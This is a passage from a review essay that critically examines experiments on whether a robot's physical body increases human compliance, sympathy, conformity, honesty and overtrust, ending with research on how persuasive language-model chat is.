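The robots also asked people to do different things. A person can rename another file without agreeing that it needs renaming. Pepper's suggestions, however, worked only if people thought the robot was more likely to be right than they were, and being in charge of the session is no evidence of a good memory. Formal authority could therefore make people feel obliged to continue a task without making them more willing to accept the robot's judgement, and might even make them less willing. This would fit the pattern in which presence seemed to affect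 compliance more than belief, although the difference here would come from the robot's role, not its body.

Other findings on robot authority are mixed. McClurg summarises an experiment by Sembroski and colleagues in which people were more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues put people in a team with a human and a robot, and found that whichever of the two had authority influenced them more. But Jois and Wagner found that people may not accept a robot's right to punish them. This is consistent with Pepper's weaker influence when it threatened penalties, and suggests that people may accept a robot's right to lead a task more readily than its right to punish them.

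People may also approve of a stern robot as long as it is dealing with someone else. In online studies published in 2025, Americans watched videos of robots correcting a person who had already ignored a polite reminder. In one study, 98 people saw ERICA, a realistic female android, respond with politeness, logical argument, displeasure or anger. Viewers tended to favour displeasure towards someone breaking a smoking ban and anger towards someone breaking COVID-19 rules, but were divided when the person had ignored advice about diet. The researchers think this is because smoking and breaking COVID-19 rules can harm other people.

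A further 100 people compared the android ERICA with CommU, a small childlike robot. They said they would be more inclined to obey ERICA when it was authoritative and CommU when it was displeased. This suggests that the right tone for an order depends on what the robot looks like, but people saw both robots on video, so the comparison didn't test the effect of sharing a room with them. The robots in these studies also didn't scold or give orders to the participants themselves. People who approve when a robot scolds a smoker may react quite differently when it scolds them, as some of those who met the guard at the exit perhaps did.

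Chang and colleagues tried to give a robot authority without sternness or an official role. They interviewed 11 researchers about how they keep participants from suspecting that someone is secretly controlling a robot, then had the robot Pepper do the opposite. Pepper held open-ended conversations, replied after irregular delays, moved at varying speeds and seemed to know what people were doing without looking at them. Chang and colleagues wanted people to sense either unusual ability or a human controlling the robot.

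In an online experiment with 942 people, these behaviours made participants comply with more of Pepper's requests, even though they rated the robot as having less authority. A robot's perceived authority is therefore not a reliable guide to how much people will do for it. Participants saw Pepper only on video, so a robot on a screen can become harder to refuse without any change to its body.

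## Pleas, group pressure and being watched

A robot with no authority can still make refusal uncomfortable. It can feel cruel to ignore a plea and mean to refuse a favour. Disagreeing with a group makes a person stand out, and cheating in front of a witness risks disapproval. Researchers have tested all these pressures with robots, but mostly by comparing a robot with a human, a silent robot or an empty room. Those comparisons show whether a robot can exert the pressure, but not whether it needs a body to do so. The experiments on sympathy, however, directly compared a physical robot with a version that had no body.

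### Begging to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people, nearly all students, the chance to turn off a robot they had just met (*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*). Each person spent about ten minutes alone with a Nao robot controlled by a hidden experimenter, planning a week of activities with it and then playing a question-and-answer game. Afterwards the experimenter told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, the robot then begged them not to and said it was scared that it would stay dark.

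Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 42, so the plea almost certainly had some effect. But 70% of the people who heard it tried to switch the robot off, although leaving it on had no downside for them.

The reasons people gave for leaving the robot on suggest that guilt made its plea hard to refuse. Of the 14 who did so, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. But three said they had a free choice, and two were curious whether it would keep interacting, so some may not have felt pressure.

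The robot had joked and talked about itself with half of the participants and kept to the task with the other half. People liked the friendly version more, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on. When the robot pleaded, those who switched it off hesitated for 14.4 seconds on average if it had been businesslike and 6.2 seconds if it had been friendly. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from such a machinelike robot confused people. Hesitation is a poor measure of sympathy, because puzzled people also hesitate. The times in the businesslike group also varied widely, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

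In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014), participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it appeared to have just built and be proud of. When the robot protested and acted distressed, people were less likely to make it finish the job and felt less comfortable giving the order. Refusing the plea meant repeating the order to a robot that seemed upset, which is probably harder than pressing a button once.

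Pleas seem much weaker when a human is urging the opposite. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues in which a robot played the learner in Milgram's shock procedure. Participants felt compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them gave it the maximum shock when the experimenter told them to. In the switch-off experiment, nobody was pressing participants to turn the robot off. A plea may sway people who hardly care about the decision, but not make them defy an experimenter.

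### Sympathy for physical and on-screen robots

None of these experiments included a robot on a screen, so they show that a robot's plea can work but not that the robot's body makes the plea more effective. If a body makes people feel sorrier for a robot, though, it might also make the robot's pleas harder to refuse.

In *A Simulated Robot versus a Real Robot*, Seo (2015) tested the first half of that idea at the University of Manitoba. People played Sudoku with a Nao robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot made small talk to build rapport, then began to malfunction, told them it was afraid of losing its memory, and finally lost it. Participants met either the physical robot, an animated copy on a screen, or a mixed-reality version shown on a display as if it were standing on the real table. They then rated how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions from 1 to 5, giving a total empathy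 score between 24 and 120.

Empathy differed significantly between the three versions (F(2,36) = 3.43, p < 0.05), and Seo concludes that people empathised more with the physical robot. The degrees of freedom imply 39 participants, or about 13 per version. They also allow a rough estimate of the size of the effect:

share of variation explained = (2 × 3.43) / (2 × 3.43 + 36) ≈ 0.16

The type of robot accounted for about 16% of the variation in people's scores, which is a fairly large effect but an uncertain one with so few participants. The overall test shows only that the three versions were not all alike, not that the physical robot did better than each of the others. *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, a conference paper by Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues from the same year, reports the same work as the thesis, so it is not a separate confirmation.

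*What makes people empathize with an emotional robot?* (Kwak and colleagues, 2013) provides some independent support, finding that people empathised more with a physically embodied robot than with a disembodied one. In another experiment, people empathised more with a robot that conveyed a distant human's feelings than with one that expressed its own. A company might therefore win more sympathy with a robot that passes on a real person's distress than with one that claims to be afraid of the dark.

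These are the clearest effects of a body among the studies in this section, but the comparisons don't separate the effect of having a body from the effect of being in the room. The researchers also measured what people felt and did not ask them to do anything for the robot. In Horstmann's experiment, people liked the friendly robot more but didn't spare it more often, so warmer feelings don't necessarily change behaviour.

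People can also feel sympathy for a robot they see only on a screen. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes a study in which 40 people watched video clips of a robot that cried and choked when someone mistreated it. The viewers became physically agitated and reported negative emotions afterwards. A robot's physical presence therefore probably strengthens sympathy more than it creates it.

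### Donations and favours

Asking for money is a tougher test than asking to stay switched on, because agreeing costs people money. *Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, 2009) describes a six-week study at the Museum of Science in Boston, where a humanoid robot with an expressive face asked visitors for donations. The study varied the robot's apparent gender, whether it touched people, how close it was to them, and whether they could see the person operating it.

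Siegel, Breazeal and Norton reported in a separate paper on the same study that men were more likely to donate to the female version of the robot, while women showed little preference. A designer could give an animated character a female voice just as easily, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a body. Touch and closeness require a machine in the room. Siegel concludes that both had a large impact on how people interacted with the robot, but that conclusion covers people's opinions as well as their donations.

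Most donations were close to either $0 or $5, so the robot's main effect, if any, would have been on whether people gave at all. The study didn't test donation requests from a screen or a poster, so it can't show whether the robot raised more money than a cheaper alternative would have.

A requester can also make refusal harder by first asking for something large, which most people refuse, and then for something smaller. This is called the door-in-the-face technique. The smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. In *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023) tried this with a scripted humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany.

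The robot asked 53 passers-by to help international students for two hours a week over the next two years. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event. It asked another 49 people only about the single event.

| | Large request first: agreed to either | Small request only: agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in Goslar | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| First human experiment (Cialdini and colleagues) | 50.0% | 16.7% |
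| Later human replication (Genschow and colleagues) | 53.5% | 24.7% |

The technique did not help the robot. The difference of −9.5 percentage points is not significant (p = 0.34), and its 95% interval runs from about −29 to +10. The result is compatible with a small benefit, but not with the gains of around 30 points that human requesters achieved.

Büttner and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the people who refused the two-year commitment with those whom the robot asked only about the single event. This comparison makes the result look much worse for the robot, since only 22.5% of the first group agreed to the event, significantly fewer than the 51% in the second. But it removes the 13 most willing people from the first group and nobody from the second.

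The technique may have failed because 13 people, almost a quarter of the group, accepted the supposedly outrageous request. Perhaps they did so because the robot asked only whether they could imagine helping "in principle". The researchers had also persuaded everyone to stop and talk to the robot beforehand, so the least obliging passers-by had probably left. And people may not see a robot's smaller request as a concession, since a robot gives up nothing by asking for less. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

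People sometimes return favours to machines. In an experiment by Fogg that Büttner and colleagues describe, 76 people worked with either a helpful or an unhelpful virtual agent, and those with the helpful agent spent more time helping it afterwards. So a machine can create a sense of obligation without a body. Offering money may have the opposite effect. When a robot in a study by Sandoval and colleagues paid people for a favour during a game of rock-paper-scissors, they later helped it less than when it asked for the favour for free.

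The reverse technique, known as foot-in-the-door, has worked better for robots. The requester asks for a small favour and then a larger one, which is harder to refuse because refusing would clash with people's image of themselves as helpful. Lee and Liang found a strong effect with a robot, whether or not people considered it credible. Who is asking may matter less because the pressure comes from people's wish to be consistent.

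### When several robots agree

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of several lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Many participants gave the group's wrong answer at least once. Some doubted what they saw, and others knew the group was wrong but did not want to be the only one to disagree.

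In *A peer pressure experiment*, Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) repeated this procedure with a group of Nao robots. Adults conformed to a group of humans but not significantly to the robots.

Vollmer and colleagues (2018) found the same contrast in *Children conform, adults resist*, but only among adults. The 60 adults gave in to human peers but resisted three small humanoid robots. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, who gave the right answer 87% of the time when alone. With the robots present, this fell to 75%, and 74% of the wrong answers matched the robots' answers.

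The children may have gone along with the robots because they were afraid of standing out, which would be compliance without belief, or because they thought the robots knew better, which would be a change in belief. Vollmer and colleagues did not compare the robots with animated characters, so it is unclear whether children would resist a group of faces on a tablet. That question matters for companion robots and children's products, which come as both physical robots and on-screen characters.

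The adults' resistance is easier to explain, because disagreeing with a group is hard when people care about belonging to it. *Scammed by Robots* (2025) notes that people often see robots as outsiders, which can make people more competitive and less cooperative. An adult has little reason to go along with three outsiders who are wrong about a line that anyone can see. But the robots in both studies were small and childlike, so adults might respond differently to larger ones.

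Adults are also less resistant when there is no obvious right answer. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues used a computer game in which each pump of a balloon earns money, but a balloon that bursts pays nothing. People played alone, beside a silent robot, or beside a robot that urged them to keep pumping. Those whom the robot encouraged took more risks, while the silent robot made no difference. No group heard the same encouragement from a loudspeaker, so the experiment can't show whether the robot's body added anything to its words.

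### Cheating in front of a robot

A robot may also influence people without asking for anything. If people behave better when they feel watched, a robot that seems to look at them could discourage cheating. Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues tested this in *Robot Presence and Human Honesty* (2015) by paying people to give wrong answers.

Sixty people in Pittsburgh saw brief displays of dots and judged which side had more. In two blocks of 42 rounds each, they earned 10 cents whenever they chose one particular side and 1 cent whenever they chose the other, though the instructions still asked them to be accurate. They did this alone, with a human in the room, or with a robot head on the table. The robot was a tablet on a motorised neck, with two eyes on its screen. It glanced around the room and sometimes at the participant, and the human followed prompts to look around in the same way. Neither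 the robot nor the human could see the participant's screen.

Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both directions, so the researchers measured cheating as

cheating index = share of errors that paid more − share of errors that paid less

The average index was 0.286 for people alone, 0.199 for those with the robot and 0.201 for those with the human. Over 84 rounds, the difference between being alone and having company was about seven answers, worth roughly 65 cents.

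Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the robot reduced cheating as much as the human did, but the evidence is weak. They combined the robot and human groups only after seeing the data, and got p = 0.05 from a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that having company increases cheating. The usual two-tailed test gives about 0.10. Their other measure of cheating, the drop in accuracy when wrong answers paid more, did not differ between the groups (p = 0.9).

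People's feelings about the two observers differed more. They thought the robot looked at them 46% of the time and the human 27%, although both followed the same program. Yet they felt less guilty after the task with the robot (1.50 on a seven-point scale) than with the human (2.42). So the robot made people feel watched without making them feel judged, which may limit how much evaluation apprehension a robot can cause.

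Six studies in Petisca's doctoral thesis support some of this. A robot that looked at people reduced cheating, but one that made small talk did not. Players also cheated less as a game went on when the robot showed it was aware of what they were doing. People thought it was wrong to be dishonest towards a robot but expected to feel little guilt about it, partly because robots have limited abilities.

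In another of Petisca's experiments, people did the task at home, either alone or with a video of a robot looking at them, and cheated equally either way. Together with the result for the robot that looked at people, this hints that a watcher is more effective in the room than on a screen. But the two results come from separate experiments, and people at home may have been sure that a video couldn't see them. The exam invigilator study compared a physical and a virtual robot more directly and found no clear difference in cheating. Even a picture of eyes may be enough to change behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which one increased payments into an honesty box for coffee.

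Some of the same researchers then studied the question outside the laboratory. In *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues (2016) left a tray of sweet snacks with a "Reserved" sign in a university common area. In three sessions nobody guarded it, in three a human sat reading beside it, and in three a tall, slender robot with a moving head stood there. Neither the human nor the robot spoke.

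| Observer | Passed by | Looked at the table | Took a snack | Share of those who looked | Share of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 308 | 106 | 9 | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Human | 210 | 95 | 2 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Robot | 303 | 219 | 15 | 6.8% | 5.0% |

The robot seems to have deterred almost nobody who looked at the table. It also drew more attention to the table, with 72% of passers-by looking when the robot was there, against 34% when the table was unguarded. As a result, the theft rate among all passers-by was highest with the robot, which suggests that a guard that makes people notice the snacks may cause more theft than it prevents.

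However, 13 of the 15 people who took a snack in front of the robot did so in a single session. In the other two sessions, only 2 of the 117 people who looked took one, a rate as low as with the human. Four of the 15 had just watched someone else take a snack, so one theft may have prompted several others. With only three sessions for each observer, the study can't show whether the robot usually fails to deter theft or failed only in that session.

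The words and actions of passers-by suggest why a robot might fail. One student told a friend that the robot wasn't listening, so they could take a cookie. Another got a friend to turn the robot round first. Forlizzi and colleagues think people asked themselves whether the robot could catch them, whereas with the human observer they also cared what that person would think. In the laboratory, participants were alone with the robot and knew researchers would see their results, so they had more reason to be careful. In the common area, people could test the robot, see that nothing happened, and help themselves.

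## Following a robot's advice when it may be wrong

The students who took snacks in front of the robot guard had worked out that it wouldn't stop them. People seem slower to recognize the limits of a robot that gives advice. In several experiments, participants watched a robot make obvious mistakes and, a few minutes later, did what it told them to do.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so someone can rely on a robot without trusting it, perhaps because following a robot is a novelty. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable.

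To demonstrate overtrust, researchers have to show that people rely on a robot more than is warranted. They do this by letting people see the robot fail, or by giving it no information on which to base its advice.

### A robot guide in a staged fire

The best-known demonstration is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues. It reports that all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a staged fire, although half of them had seen it navigate badly minutes before.

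Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher drove a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. The robot led each volunteer to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in by.

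Following the robot was a reasonable choice, because the way out that people knew led through smoke and the robot was pointing to a real exit. The experiment also had no group that saw only a lit sign, so it didn't test whether people would have followed a sign just as readily. And because everyone followed the robot, the experiment couldn't show how much its earlier mistakes mattered. With 13 out of 13 people following the faulty robot, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to 100%, so the mistakes might have put off up to a quarter of people.

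The smaller follow-up tests are better evidence of overtrust. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Some went towards the room even though furniture blocked it. In another, an experimenter told people beforehand that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it. But the follow-ups had only 16 volunteers in total, out of 42 in the whole project.

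The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Only a mistake by the robot during the emergency itself made people less willing to follow it.

A robot's mistakes seem to damage trust more when people see it on a screen. In the 2017 study, people recruited online had to find their way out of a virtual office building and chose before each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. A good guide reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one either took 90 seconds or led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. Bad guidance lowered self-reported trust by 53%, and trust correlated closely with choosing to use the robot (0.745, where 1 is a perfect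 correlation).

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2021 review by Wagner, describes a virtual evacuation that resembled the staged fire more closely. A robot led people to a meeting room, either with or without making mistakes, and then an emergency began. Either one robot then led the way to an exit, or a series of stationary robots pointed towards it. Some people also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table shows how many people followed the robots.

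| Situation | One robot led the way | Several robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

The robot's physical body may not explain why people were more forgiving of its mistakes than of a simulated robot's, since the people in the real building also had smoke, an alarm and little time to think. The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that this pressure made the robot an authority figure. However, only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot's guidance in the one other evacuation experiment with a physical robot that Wagner knew of. Wagner's own laboratory has tried to confirm its simulation results with physical robots, with mixed success.

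### Odd requests at home and at the door

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues tested requests that, unlike the advice in the staged fire, seemed to have no purpose. Forty people came one at a time to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot received them. It worked properly for some visitors, but for the rest it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

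The robot then asked each visitor to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, logging in with a password the robot gave them. People rated the faulty robot significantly less trustworthy than the working one, but they complied with its requests about as often. Their willingness did depend on whether they could undo the action.

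A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), analyses how the visitors explained themselves. The researchers classed 26 of the 40 visitors' answers as "autopilot", meaning that they had simply followed instructions. Six visitors expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, but nobody asked about this directly, so more may have complied for that reason. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, so they may have been obeying a human, as in the file-renaming experiments.

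People may be just as compliant when a robot contradicts their own memory. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a home healthcare robot, many participants were inclined to follow the robot's recommendations even when they suspected that it was malfunctioning or that a third party had interfered. This happened whether the robot was more or less transparent. The researchers suggest that accepting a machine's instructions simply takes less effort than questioning them.

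In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), Booth remotely drove a knee-high wheeled robot up to students outside keycard-access residences at Harvard and had it ask to be let in. The students did not know they were in an experiment, so they could not have let the robot in just to help the experiment.

| Request | Who the robot asked | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| To enter | Lone individuals | 3 of 16 (19%) |
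| To enter | Groups | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To leave | Lone individuals | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The difference between individuals and groups is large, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 83 percentage points. Booth suggested that people feel safer in numbers. The gap may also arise partly because only one member of a group has to open the door. If each person were as willing as a lone individual, a group of three would let the robot in 46% of the time, and a group of six 71% of the time. The comparison between entering and leaving is too small to show that people treated the two requests alike, because its interval runs from about −15 to +57 points.

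Zewe (2016) reports in *Study: Do humans trust robots too much?* that individuals let the robot in 76% of the time when it carried cookies for a made-up delivery company, much more often than when it didn't. Only one of the 108 people in the study asked whether the robot had card access. One student ran away and called security, and another admitted letting the robot in to get a Snapchat video.

Booth and colleagues define overtrust as the unfounded belief that a robot does not intend to deceive and carries no risk. By that definition, some of the people who opened the door did not overtrust the robot, because they recognised the risk. Those who said they had thought it might be a bomb let it in 87% of the time. They may have thought the risk too small to matter, or found it awkward to refuse. People also hold doors open for human strangers, and the study had no human for comparison, so it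 can't show that a robot gets in more easily than a person with a box of cookies.

### Reversing a decision to kill

Unlike the experiments above, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) compared a physical robot with the same adviser on a screen. The robot's advice was deliberately worthless.

In the first experiment, 135 students took part in a simulated drone mission. The researchers told them that mistakes would kill civilians, and showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, the students saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the students had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

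The robot then agreed or disagreed. It had told the students that it could process such images but sometimes made mistakes. In fact it analysed nothing, and it disagreed in half the rounds whether or not the student was right. The students made a second judgement, heard the robot's reaction to it, and decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them afterwards whether they had been correct.

RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall with an expressive projected face, advised 66 students. An animated version, projected at the same height and about the same distance, advised the other 69. Both ran without a hidden operator and used the same words and movements.

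Students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. Their final decision about whether to kill went against their initial identification in 61.9% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in identifying targets was 72.1% before any advice, but fell to 53.8%, close to chance, when the robot disagreed.

The physical robot had no significant effect on any of this. A reversal rate near 60% leaves plenty of room for a body to raise or lower it, so this null result is more informative than the one in the staged fire. It still doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Converted from the log-odds in the paper to percentages, the 95% interval allows a gap between the two versions of up to about 18 percentage points in one direction and 7 in the other. (This assumes that the published coefficient describes rounds where the robot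 disagreed, the only reading that fits the reversal rates.)

Students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 on a five-point scale, against 3.86) and more alive. Across both versions, those who thought the robot more intelligent also reversed more often. A body could therefore have a slight indirect influence that this experiment was too small to detect. But students rated the robot after the task, so some may have called it intelligent to justify having listened to it.

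Holbrook and colleagues took the link with intelligence as a sign that people reversed because they thought the robot was competent, and not just to conform. The confidence ratings complicate this interpretation, because students who reversed adopted the robot's answer without becoming surer of it. They were about 49% confident before the robot spoke and 48% confident afterwards. Students who kept their original answer had started out more confident, at about 66%.

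Whether this counts as overtrust depends on what the students could have known. They relied on the robot far too much given its true accuracy. But someone who is unsure of an answer and believes a partner is better than chance should usually switch when the partner disagrees. The students had no feedback that could have shown them the robot was unreliable. Its disagreeing with them half the time might have made them suspicious, but because they found the task hard, they could also have blamed themselves.

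### Did human-likeness hide the effect of a body?

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that both versions of their robot were so humanlike that this masked any effect of having a physical body. If so, human-likeness should have a strong influence, and a body should matter more for a less humanlike machine.

Their second experiment varied how human-like the adviser was. 423 American adults did the same task online with one of three on-screen advisers. One was the animated humanoid, and another was an inert machine with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third was the same machine, but after explaining the task it gave its verdicts only in a text box.

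| Adviser | Participants | Identifications reversed after it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, physical or projected (first experiment) | 135 | 58.3% |
| Humanoid on a screen | 146 | 67.9% |
| Talking machine on a screen | 139 | 68.9% |
| Machine with a text box | 138 | 65.1% |

Taking away the face, gestures and spoken reactions lowered reversals by less than three percentage points. The effect was statistically significant but small, and the talking machine did at least as well as the humanoid. An influence this weak is unlikely to have hidden a strong effect of physical presence. (The higher rates online don't show that screens are more persuasive, because the participants and the setting also differed.)

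The experiment had no physical robot, so it can't show whether a body matters more for a plain machine. Testing that requires varying both human-likeness and physical presence, as *Driving With Agents* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2022) did with 116 people in a driving simulator. An assistant appeared either on a tablet or as a small figure on the dashboard, and had either just a head or a head, torso, arms and legs. People trusted the more humanlike assistant less when it was physically present than when it was on the screen, apparently because they felt less in control.

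Cheng and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that human-likeness overwhelmed the effect of a body. If it had, drivers should have trusted the humanlike assistant about equally in both forms. But the result doesn't refute the explanation, because drivers may be unusually protective of their control, and the study measured trust with a questionnaire, not by whether people followed bad advice.

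A simpler explanation is that the robot's body was irrelevant to the task. The advice concerned a picture projected on a wall, and standing in the room gave the robot no better view of it. Participants in the online experiment rated their adviser's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.85. People who expect a machine to be better than they are at recognising images have a reason to defer to it, whatever it looks like. This explanation also fits the results of the survival problems, in which a robot in the room changed people's rankings no more than a voice did.

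### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

People lost trust in the faulty home robot but still complied with it. By contrast, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a robot's errors reliably reduced both trust and influence.

Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes an experiment in which fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, while a hidden operator followed a script. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded. The others met a motionless one that spoke the same words. Each man had a short chat with the robot and did two tasks, choosing the most useful of three survival items and ranking five paintings. The robot tried to change his mind in both tasks.

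Pepper made sense in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half, and their reported trust in both versions of the robot dropped sharply.

The robot's influence may have fallen because the men lost trust in it, but they may also have rejected its arguments on their merits, since an illogical argument is less convincing whoever makes it. A study could separate these explanations by having the robot make mistakes and then argue well. The errors also came last in every session Drexel describes, when the men may have been tired. According to the published abstract, further analyses with a varied order gave only small support for the pattern of results.

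The researchers also measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain with a forehead sensor, and oxytocin, a hormone linked to bonding, in saliva. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in regions that people use to detect broken norms and work out others' intentions. Higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust, which was also associated with less influence. The researchers think people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's as technical faults. This chain of links comes from exploratory analyses and remains a hypothesis to test.

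Accounts of the study disagree about whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that people lost trust faster and further with the expressive robot. But in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026), four of the researchers write that errors reduced trust in the robot and its influence whether or not it was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The abstract says that expressive design "can make robot errors disproportionately damaging to trust". It is safest to conclude only that expressiveness did not protect the robot from losing people's trust.

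Other experiments suggest that charm can sometimes help a robot that makes mistakes. Salem and colleagues found earlier that people liked a humanoid more when it occasionally made inappropriate gestures. Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted a robot that reacted emotionally to its own mistake more than a neutral version that made no mistake. Pepper seems to have carried on as if nothing was wrong, which may be why its charm didn't help. Ayaz and colleagues want to test whether an apology would repair the damage, and they caution that they studied only young men and one robot.

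Errors may reduce a robot's influence mainly when they cast doubt on its current advice. Pepper's mistakes were in its arguments, and people had time to judge them. In the staged fire, a wrong turn on the way to a meeting room was little evidence of whether the robot knew where the exits were, and only mistakes during the emergency made people hesitate. The home robot study fits this explanation less well, since the robot's strange requests should have raised doubts. But its visitors, unlike the men with Pepper, had not already made a choice to defend.

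A hidden person operated Pepper and the guide robot, and Booth drove the robot at Harvard. Heron and Lau (2026) note in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers rarely study how trust forms when a robot runs entirely on its own. A real robot's mistakes may be harder to notice than scripted ones, which happen at planned times.

### Whether overtrust needs a body

People follow unreliable machines that have no physical presence. In the drone task, people changed their decision almost two thirds of the time when the text box gave a different answer. Before the online maze experiments, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested a simulated robot that searched the whole building except the exit and then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Salem and colleagues compare their visitors to drivers who follow satellite navigation into danger.

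The direct comparisons don't suggest that a body makes people much more likely to follow a robot's advice when it may be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between the physical and projected robots, and the pooled results on acceptance, which include trust, are consistent with at most a modest average effect of physical presence. Wagner describes another comparison in which people interpreted a robot's evacuation directions about equally well whether it was simulated, on video or in front of them. The comparison didn't test whether they would follow those directions in an emergency.

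General deference to automated advice could explain much of what these experiments found, but probably not all of it. Throwing away a friend's letters is more like doing a favour than accepting information. It resembles the Yale request to throw away books, which people complied with more when the robot was in the room. A body may therefore matter more for the home robot's requests than for judgements about aerial images, but Salem and colleagues could not test this because they had no on-screen robot for comparison.

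A body can also make misplaced trust more dangerous without making people more trusting. A chatbot that persuades a student to let it into a building still can't go through the door, whereas Booth's robot could have carried something dangerous inside. A guide robot can also stand where people have to choose a direction. In the virtual evacuation, far more people followed a robot that went ahead of them than robots that stood and pointed. All of those robots were simulated, so the advantage came from how the robot guided people, not from its physical presence. In a real building, though, only a machine that can move could lead people this way.

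## What a body adds to a language model

In the drone task, advice in a text box changed people's answers almost as often as advice from a talking humanoid on a screen. The adviser did little more than agree or disagree. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can also give reasons, answer objections and adjust to what someone has just said. Few of the robots in earlier experiments could do this without a hidden operator. If a model's words are already very persuasive, a body may add little and might even make them less persuasive.

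### How persuasive a text window is

Most of the evidence on persuasive language models comes from typed conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK chat with one of 19 models told to argue for a particular stance on a political issue. People rated their agreement with the stance on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted agreement by almost 12 points.

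A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers also gave the models different persuasion strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral appeals tailored to people's values did worse than the basic instruction, as did a technique that canvassers use to build understanding with voters. Giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

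These results matter for robots because a body should mainly help with rapport and attention. If people change their minds mostly because of the number of facts they hear, a friendly presence adds less to persuasion.

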